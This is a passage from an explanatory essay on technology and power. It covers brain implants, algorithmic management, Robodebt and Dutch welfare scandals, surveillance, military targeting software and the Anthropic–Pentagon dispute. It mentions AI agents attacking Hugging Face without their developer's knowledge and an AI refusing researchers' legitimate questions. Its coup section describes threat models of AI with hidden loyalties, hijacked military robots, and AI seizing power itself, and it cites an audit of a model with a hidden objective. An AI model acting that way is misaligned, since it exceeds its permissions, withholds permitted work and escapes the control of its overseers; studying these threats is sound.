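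Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people crude vision by stimulating the retina. It stopped making the device in 2019, then nearly went bankrupt and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that more than 350 people had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. One recipient, Ross Doerr, struggled to get information from the company when his doctors wanted to give him an MRI.

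Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes, even though it still worked. Bankruptcy is a less dramatic danger than mind control, but it has already deprived people of abilities they relied on.

### Laws on neural data

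Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment.

Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024, but only where a company uses the data to identify someone. California's law, in force since January 2025, has no such condition. It also covers signals from nerves outside the brain, so it could apply to wristbands. But it excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data, such as a guess about someone's mood based on how they type. The European Union's AI Act deals with some of those guesses by banning most emotion inference in schools and workplaces.

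UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and advises against non-medical use by children, but no country has to follow it. The Chilean and American measures protect people's data but don't require manufacturers to keep implants working.

### Giving agency back

So far, implants have mostly restored abilities lost to illness or injury. Card's participant kept a full-time job while paralysed. Another person, with late-stage ALS, used an implant at home for about seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that a 68-year-old woman had used its wireless speech implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. This is the company's account of one patient, the first of ten planned participants, according to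 Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak*. A wire under her skin carries the signals to a transmitter in her chest, so she doesn't need a cable through the scalp, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*.

By the definition used here, these people gained a great deal of agency. They have more real options, and one gained the means to earn a living. The machine carries out the person's intentions, so calling the person a gadget would reverse the relationship.

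This reply works less well for people who have not lost an ability. In his Davos speech, Harari worries that governments, companies and armies will enhance the traits they need, such as intelligence and discipline, and neglect compassion. No existing implant can enhance such traits. If one ever could, consent would matter even more than it does now, because a soldier might be ordered to get the implant, whereas a patient can refuse to join a trial.

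## Workers and citizens managed by algorithms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. It is the nearest most people come to being a "biological gadget" in the figurative sense, directed by software but with no device in their bodies. Public agencies similarly use software to decide whom to investigate and how much money to demand back.

### One warehouse shift

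The US Senate HELP Committee's report on Amazon's warehouses, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), is one of the most detailed accounts of such a job. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of Amazon, chaired the committee, and his staff conducted 135 interviews. Workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the report is better evidence of how the system works than of how most workers feel about it. Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents and says the committee twisted the facts to support "a false narrative".

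A stower, who puts incoming goods into storage, scans her badge at the start of a shift and learns her rate, the number of items she should handle per hour. Rates vary between buildings and jobs. Stowers told the committee about rates of up to 350. People who seal small packages by machine told it about rates of 600, or one every six seconds. At some stations a timer restarts whenever the worker scans an item. One man had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including any time he spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a machine to work again.

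The committee never obtained the formula behind the rates. But a worker gave it a spreadsheet in which many of the building's daily goals come from Amazon's internal websites, which suggests that floor managers don't set them.

Amazon workers can get a warning for being slow or idle. Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. It also adds up the time a worker is inactive without a reason it accepts. On 22 December 2023 the system recorded 48 idle minutes for one employee between 7.30 a.m. and 12.10 p.m. The employee said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

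So a human can overrule the software, as this one partly did, but Amazon measures its managers too. In some buildings a program lists the checks managers must do each day, and they have to question the slowest workers. If the building misses its goals, they must explain why to their superiors. One junior manager disliked pushing people to work harder and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?"

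If a rule warns the slowest 5% of workers, some people will always be warned, however hard everyone works. In a team of 100, if everyone speeds up by a tenth, the same five people are still the slowest. In 2020 Amazon's rule applied only to people working at half the expected rate or less, which would largely solve this problem, but the Senate HELP Committee could not find out whether that limit still existed. Amazon says it fires very few people this way.

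### How common it is

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The OECD asked them whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

| Where | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
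|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes any program that allocates shifts, whether or not it uses AI, so it covers a café with scheduling software as well as an Amazon warehouse. Fewer managers reported tools for sanctioning poor work (14% across all six countries) or rewarding good work (23%). In the United States, however, more than three-quarters of managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool.

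The OECD survey, which did not include workers, found that about 60% of managers thought the tools improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Managers are supposed to overrule the software, but 27% said they couldn't follow its reasoning. The same share worried about workers' health.

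According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), most of these systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, but they still often make work more intense.

### Pace, injury and pay

Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and the Senate HELP Committee calculates that its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other companies' warehouses. The second figure is higher because the industry average includes Amazon. Amazon replies that over five years its deliveries became faster while its injury rates fell, but it also says that fast delivery doesn't come from pushing people. If so, delivery speed doesn't measure how fast people work, and the trend is weak evidence of whether a faster pace injures them.

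At the start of the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining warehouse workers for being slow and gave them more time off. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, an internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked for them to become permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity. Much else changed in warehouses in 2020, so the study is not conclusive. Its documents also show that when managers could no longer write workers up for speed, they wrote more of them up for attendance, behaviour and safety, so the pressure to discipline people evidently didn't come only from the software.

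A second internal study estimated that workers picking items from shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of a lower-back injury rose, according to Silicon UK. If each pick counts as one movement, a picker working at the highest rate that workers reported, 450 picks an hour, would reach that number in a little over four hours. Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says a pilot showed that the team's proposed intervention was "ineffective" (Carrier Management, 2024).

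Machines can make the same job safer in one way and more dangerous in another. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that those with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. The robots spare workers long walks and heavy loads, but they also bring the next shelf as soon as a worker finishes with the last.

Removing workers' discretion can backfire too. From late 2017, American truck drivers had to record their hours with electronic devices instead of paper logs, which had been easy to falsify. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on working time less often, but the number of crashes did not fall. Drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding, presumably because they had the same distance to cover and could no longer hide the extra hours.

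Algorithms can also set pay. In 2023 Uber introduced a system in Britain that varies what passengers pay and what drivers receive. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers and found that the median share Uber kept had risen from 25% to 29%, and exceeded half the fare on some trips. Drivers' hourly earnings fell once adjusted for inflation. The drivers were volunteers, so others may have done better. They obtained their records by using their right under data protection law to see what Uber held about them. Outsiders could hardly have done the study without that right.

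### What workers gain and how they resist

Workers sometimes prefer a machine to a boss. In a warehouse belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned workers to a machine or a person who gave them lists of items to pick. Both handed out the lists by the same rule. Workers still considered the machine fairer, perhaps because a person can have favourites or seem to. Those who got their lists from the machine picked items about 16% to 18% faster.

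Software that directs workers can also help the least experienced. Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues (2022) studied Japanese taxi drivers who used an AI system that suggested where to look for passengers. Only the less skilled drivers benefited, which narrowed their productivity gap with skilled drivers by 14%. This is good for a new driver's income, but it also fits Russ White's warning, in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, that such software makes workers easier to replace. White gives professional driving as an example.

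Keith Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from choosing their own hours as they would have from a less flexible arrangement. The estimate predates the new pay system, but it helps explain why people accept a job in which an algorithm sets the price.

Consulting workers before introducing algorithmic management may preserve its benefits. For *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) had employees of three German manufacturers try out a simulated system and discuss it with managers and works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in German firms. Participants agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. But nobody has tested that design in daily use, and German works councils have legal powers that American warehouse workers' representatives lack.

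Other workers use the algorithm's rules to their advantage. In an online campaign called DeclineNow, couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash urged each other to reject any order worth less than $7, because the app raises its offer when nobody accepts. The history of bargaining power would lead one to expect this kind of collective refusal, which has the usual weakness that anyone who needs money today will take the $5 order. In Italy, a union sued Deliveroo, whose software ranked couriers by reliability and lowered their scores when they missed a shift, even if they were ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory and awarded the union €50,000. Workers have had less success at Amazon. Those at its Staten Island warehouse voted for a union in 2022, but the company contested the result and had still not agreed a contract when the union joined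 the Teamsters in June 2024.

### Robodebt

Workers can quit, but people who live on state benefits have no alternative. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover money from people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't produce payslips, often from years earlier, the software treated their income as the same every fortnight.

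Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while on benefits.

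Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income was not a lawful way to establish a debt. Before Robodebt, staff followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by asking employers. The new system could send 20,000 notices a week. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from 381,000. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices testified at the public inquiry.

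Recipients began comparing their notices online in 2016, and journalists took up the story. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government continued the scheme and didn't appeal, which would have risked a binding judgment. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so other recipients didn't learn about them. The scheme ended only after a legal aid service went to the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government conceded the case in November 2019.

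The Australian government later refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

None of this harm came from AI in the modern sense. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. Much of the scale came from automation, which let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official looking at each file. But the debts hurt people because the state could seize tax refunds to collect them, put the burden of proof on recipients, and ignored its own lawyers. A more intelligent system might have done less damage, and better data certainly would have. Australian employers now report pay to the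 tax office each time they pay it, so the government has much less reason to guess what people earned.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The authority pays the benefit in advance, and parents must cover part of the childcare cost themselves. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and the officials didn't know why an applicant had received a high score. The authority often stopped payments while it investigated.

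The consequences depended on a separate rule. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full personal contribution lost the entire benefit for the year. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid €9,000 of it, parents who could prove they had paid only €900 of their €1,000 share had to return the full €9,000. Officials also refused a reasonable repayment plan to parents they suspected of intent or gross negligence. Many families lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up.

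The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed the pattern among parents who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. Judges were little help, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Voters then returned the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to office.

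Victims receive at least €30,000 each. By 2025 roughly 70,000 parents had applied, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many of these were still waiting for a final settlement. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality and €3.7 million for a fraud blacklist, but these fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

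The model is more to blame here than Robodebt's arithmetic, because it helped direct suspicion at foreigners. But human investigators also selected victims. In the Eindhoven case, a team of them suspected the agency and stopped the benefits of about 300 families. If repayment had been proportional to the shortfall, a wrongly flagged family would have faced an unpleasant letter and a €100 bill. Both cases are strong evidence that a state can treat people as entries in a system, but they do little to show that it needs advanced AI to do so.

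### Who gets to deal with a human

In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) defines analog privilege as "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment from a human instead. She describes power as the ability to use systems that help and avoid those that harm, and people without power can do neither.

One of her examples is software that predicts child mistreatment. It flags poor American families who seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income people. Richer parents who pay a private therapist for the same condition leave no record for it to find. Lévesque (2024) points out in *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)* that software sorts most applicants' CVs, while headhunters telephone candidates for the top jobs. Executives' bosses then judge them on qualities like leadership, which scanners don't measure. Meta's cross-check programme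 put prominent users' posts through up to four layers of human review before removing them, and the posts stayed up in the meantime. Software could remove ordinary users' posts at once.

Harari suggested that elites might oppose digital dictatorship because they would be under surveillance too. But if they can buy or negotiate their way out, they have less reason to object, and less reason to notice that a system works badly.

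Lévesque says more research is needed to establish who has the privilege, and she notes that software also monitors lawyers hoping to become partners. A human isn't always better. She cites a study finding that child welfare services investigate 53% of Black American families at some point, compared with 28% of white ones, and this kind of bias was one of the reasons for introducing software. The Alibaba workers would presumably not have paid extra for a human. The privilege may lie in being able to choose between the two, and in being important enough for a human to take trouble over. In 2026 she extended the argument to chatbots. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, she thinks elites can resist handing their thinking to AI, while entry-level workers have to use it and learn less.

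### The right to contest a decision

Legal rights could give everyone some of what elites obtain privately. EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The law makes exceptions for contracts, consent and national laws. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the result.

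EU law would help a nurse in Germany whose lender's software refused her a car loan. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid the EU's limits on automated decisions by having an employee formally approve the result. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. That case began when an Austrian customer was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check.

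The word "solely" still leaves a large gap in the rule. The Amazon manager who exempted 14 minutes made a human decision, so the warning would probably fall outside it. Judges can examine whether the human involvement was real. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement, and ordered it to explain the decisions. Six months later another court made the company pay €584,000 for not complying fully. But even a sincere reviewer may approve whatever the software suggests, as the inexperienced radiologists did with mammograms.

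Individual appeals are a weak check on a system that makes the same mistake thousands of times. Australian recipients and Dutch parents could appeal, but the schemes ended only when lawyers, journalists and politicians challenged the rule itself.

Regulators can limit algorithmic monitoring, though slowly. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's warehouses in 2019. Data from workers' scanners fed 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million, as its *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains. It objected to keeping every worker's data for 31 days and to three indicators, including one that flagged ten minutes without a scan and one that flagged items stored less than 1.25 seconds apart. Amazon said it would turn off the speed indicator and wait 30 minutes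 before issuing an idle warning, SecurityWeek reports.

Two years later France's highest administrative court held that all three indicators were lawful, finding, for instance, that the speed signal was there to catch errors and didn't force anyone to work faster. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* adds that the court still considered the 31-day storage a breach. The regulator changed how Amazon said it would treat its workers, but the ruling leaves the company free to reverse those changes.

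California has tried more specific rules. Since 2022, warehouse employers have had to tell workers their quotas in writing and have been barred from setting quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers this notice at two sites. Amazon disputes this and says it has no fixed quotas. The fine doesn't show that anyone now works at a safer pace. In September 2026, CBS News reported that the state had also banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Like the European rule, this leaves open how much a human must do before the decision counts as theirs.

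The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a wrong decision or pay compensation. It may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or use software that puts undue pressure on them. The law presumes that a company is an employer if it directs and controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. The directive doesn't cover warehouses run by conventional employers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so evidence about its effects will take some years.

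Spain's experience is an early indication of how such rules may work. In 2021 it introduced a similar presumption of employment for couriers and required companies to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms work. Deliveroo left the country within months. Glovo kept using self-employed couriers and was fined hundreds of millions of euros. In December 2024, the day before its founder was due to appear in a criminal court over the matter, Glovo announced that it would start employing its couriers.

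## Surveillance, armed forces and the need for human cooperation

The Amazon manager who excused 14 of a worker's 48 idle minutes used a little discretion. Police officers, soldiers and officials have more, and some rulers have fallen because these people used it to refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would no longer depend on people who can refuse.

### When police and soldiers refuse

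Coercion has usually required many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, because people had to follow suspects, open letters and read reports. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting for them did not shoot. A month later, after a confusing announcement about travel rules, a crowd gathered at a Berlin border crossing. The officer on duty, Harald Jäger, could not get a clear order from his superiors and opened the gate.

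Officials can also work slowly, warn the people they are supposed to arrest, or talk to journalists. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians.

But rulers can often replace those who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army found other commanders, and its soldiers killed at least several hundred people. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once. Each person is more likely to refuse if they expect others to, so coup leaders try hard to look as if they have already won.

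### A coup without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country without persuading anybody. They are describing systems that do not exist yet, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

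They also expect there to be many such systems. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computers for 10²³ operations a second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the company's figure by the brain estimates gives the equivalent of one million to ten billion workers. The calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does, which is much of what needs to be proved.

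| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | An army buys robots trained to obey the head of state, with no clear rule about illegal orders | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command so that nobody controls enough robots for a coup |
| AI secretly loyal to one person | A chief executive has AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into later models, which the army eventually uses | Independent audits, strict internal security, and several suppliers for military AI |
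| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | A few people use it to hack military robots or secretly build their own | Share capabilities with other institutions, log how insiders use them, and oversee weapons research |

The robots would not need to outnumber the army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other troops did not intervene. AI might even help stage a coup with human soldiers. If most officers consulted the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had succeeded.

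A leader determined to seize power could remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that other powerful people would resist, and that some leaders would attempt a coup only if they already had the means. Audits also look feasible, at least for today's models. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor who can talk to a company's model but not look inside it may therefore give false reassurance.

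One objection is that armies adopt technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and are unlikely to hand their weapons to software they haven't tested. Davidson and colleagues think that war or fear of a rival could rush them. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of their paper, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI, because they can't easily use people to control it, and that this makes it easier for a disobedient system to take power for itself. A sensible plotter might hesitate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge, but a reckless one who went ahead would put everyone else in more danger.

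Sharing the strongest systems widely could also help criminals, so Davidson and colleagues would sometimes limit access to auditors, legislators and other officials.

One proposed safeguard is for AI to refuse unlawful orders. A robot might do this more reliably than conscripts, who may obey because they fear a court martial. But someone has to decide which orders the AI should refuse, and a government may not accept a company's decision.

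### Facial recognition and protest in China

The evidence is better for surveillance, which states already use. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether unrest in China led local governments to buy facial-recognition AI and whether the purchases then reduced unrest. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database that software compiles from news reports, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

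A simple correlation would have been weak evidence, because police in a fast-growing city might buy more cameras and also face more protests without either causing the other. The economists therefore used the weather, since people are less willing to demonstrate when it is bad. A dry week has no obvious effect on what police buy months later except through the protests it allows, so if purchases rise after good weather has led to protests, the protests are probably the cause.

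Beraja and colleagues also used weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that favours protest produced less unrest in areas where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI than in areas where they had bought less. The researchers concluded that unrest led to purchases and that purchases suppressed later unrest.

The firms that won these contracts also benefited. They released about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. One likely reason is that police work gave them access to large amounts of video to train their systems on. Competitors without contracts did not detectably suffer. Repression can evidently support innovation, at least in an industry that needs the kind of data police collect.

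If censors suppress news more thoroughly in places with many cameras, the unrest data could show fewer protests there even if the actual number hasn't fallen. The study also covers only one country, one technology and mostly local disputes. In November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The spread of the virus and a weak economy also contributed to that decision.

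Facial recognition reduces the resources a ruler needs for repression. But in China it made a very large police force more effective rather than replacing it, and officers still had to confront people in person.

### Surveillance abroad and in democracies

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, counted 201 deals in which Chinese companies sold facial-recognition technology abroad, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not show the same preference when buying AI from the United States. Their purchases of Chinese surveillance AI tended to coincide with a decline in their institutions, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably want more cameras, so the decline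 may have led to the purchases.

Democracies use the technology as well. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned more than three million faces, led to 962 arrests and raised ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. This error rate is low, but the force has reasons to present its own system well, and the rate doesn't measure how the cameras affect people's willingness to attend a demonstration.

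How officers use a facial recognition match also matters. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Many departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. The officers made these arrests without investigating further, although they had the authority to do so.

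In March 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events. Officials then banned Budapest Pride under the new rules. By most estimates at least 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. Software could perhaps have matched that many faces, but the state would still have needed people willing to pursue 100,000 cases and voters willing to tolerate it.

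### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to select people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. A manual check of a sample had suggested that it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two said that, early in the war, the rules permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

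The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that officers assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

Some of this conflicts with earlier evidence. The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which a Unit 8200 officer described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting, and stressed that people made the decisions. So it is fairly clear that the military had such software. No independent investigator has examined the records, so it is still disputed how carefully officers checked the software's suggestions and how many strikes depended on them.

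If the officers' account is right, an error rate of 10% would put 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Approving all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Bombing the people listed would still require pilots, planners and mechanics, who would rely on somebody else to have chosen the right targets.

Twenty seconds is also too short for judgement. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and five of the wrong names belong to women. An officer who checks only that each target is male will reject those five and approve the other 95 errors. The records will show that a human authorised every strike. To exercise judgement, the officer would need evidence from outside the system, time to consider it, and commanders who don't penalise him for rejecting names.

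People may defer even when they have time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving a suggestion that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system.

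Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot. Participants also relied on the AI more when the researchers described it as highly competent. A short training course could therefore make soldiers trust AI too much if it gives them only a little knowledge. The participants were members of the public, with no commanding officer and no lives at stake, but real operators have made similar mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen.

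### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The question of who may refuse became a legal dispute in 2026. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin quotes emails, memos and statements from both sides.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance,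 and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. He might instead invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security and compels it to serve. Amodei refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

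In a four-page memo giving the Department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, had demanded an approval role in operations, and had grown hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

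Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a dangerous saboteur. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She added that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

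Anthropic had less success in Washington, where it challenged a designation under a different statute. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing military needs during a conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the Department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task during an operation. The law firm Steptoe's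 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges cited an occasion when Claude had refused researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had discussed what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

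Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

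### A check or a takeover

The case for the government doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is trustworthy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier who can withhold or restrict vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes. But the next secretary could change that intention, and Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law already allows.

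The dispute is good evidence against the idea of a single controlling elite. A company refused the world's most powerful armed forces, and a judge sided with it. The government didn't simply absorb the company either, and each side had something the other wanted. While the case continued, officials discussed how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cyber defence. Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed the White House accord with the president who had blacklisted it.

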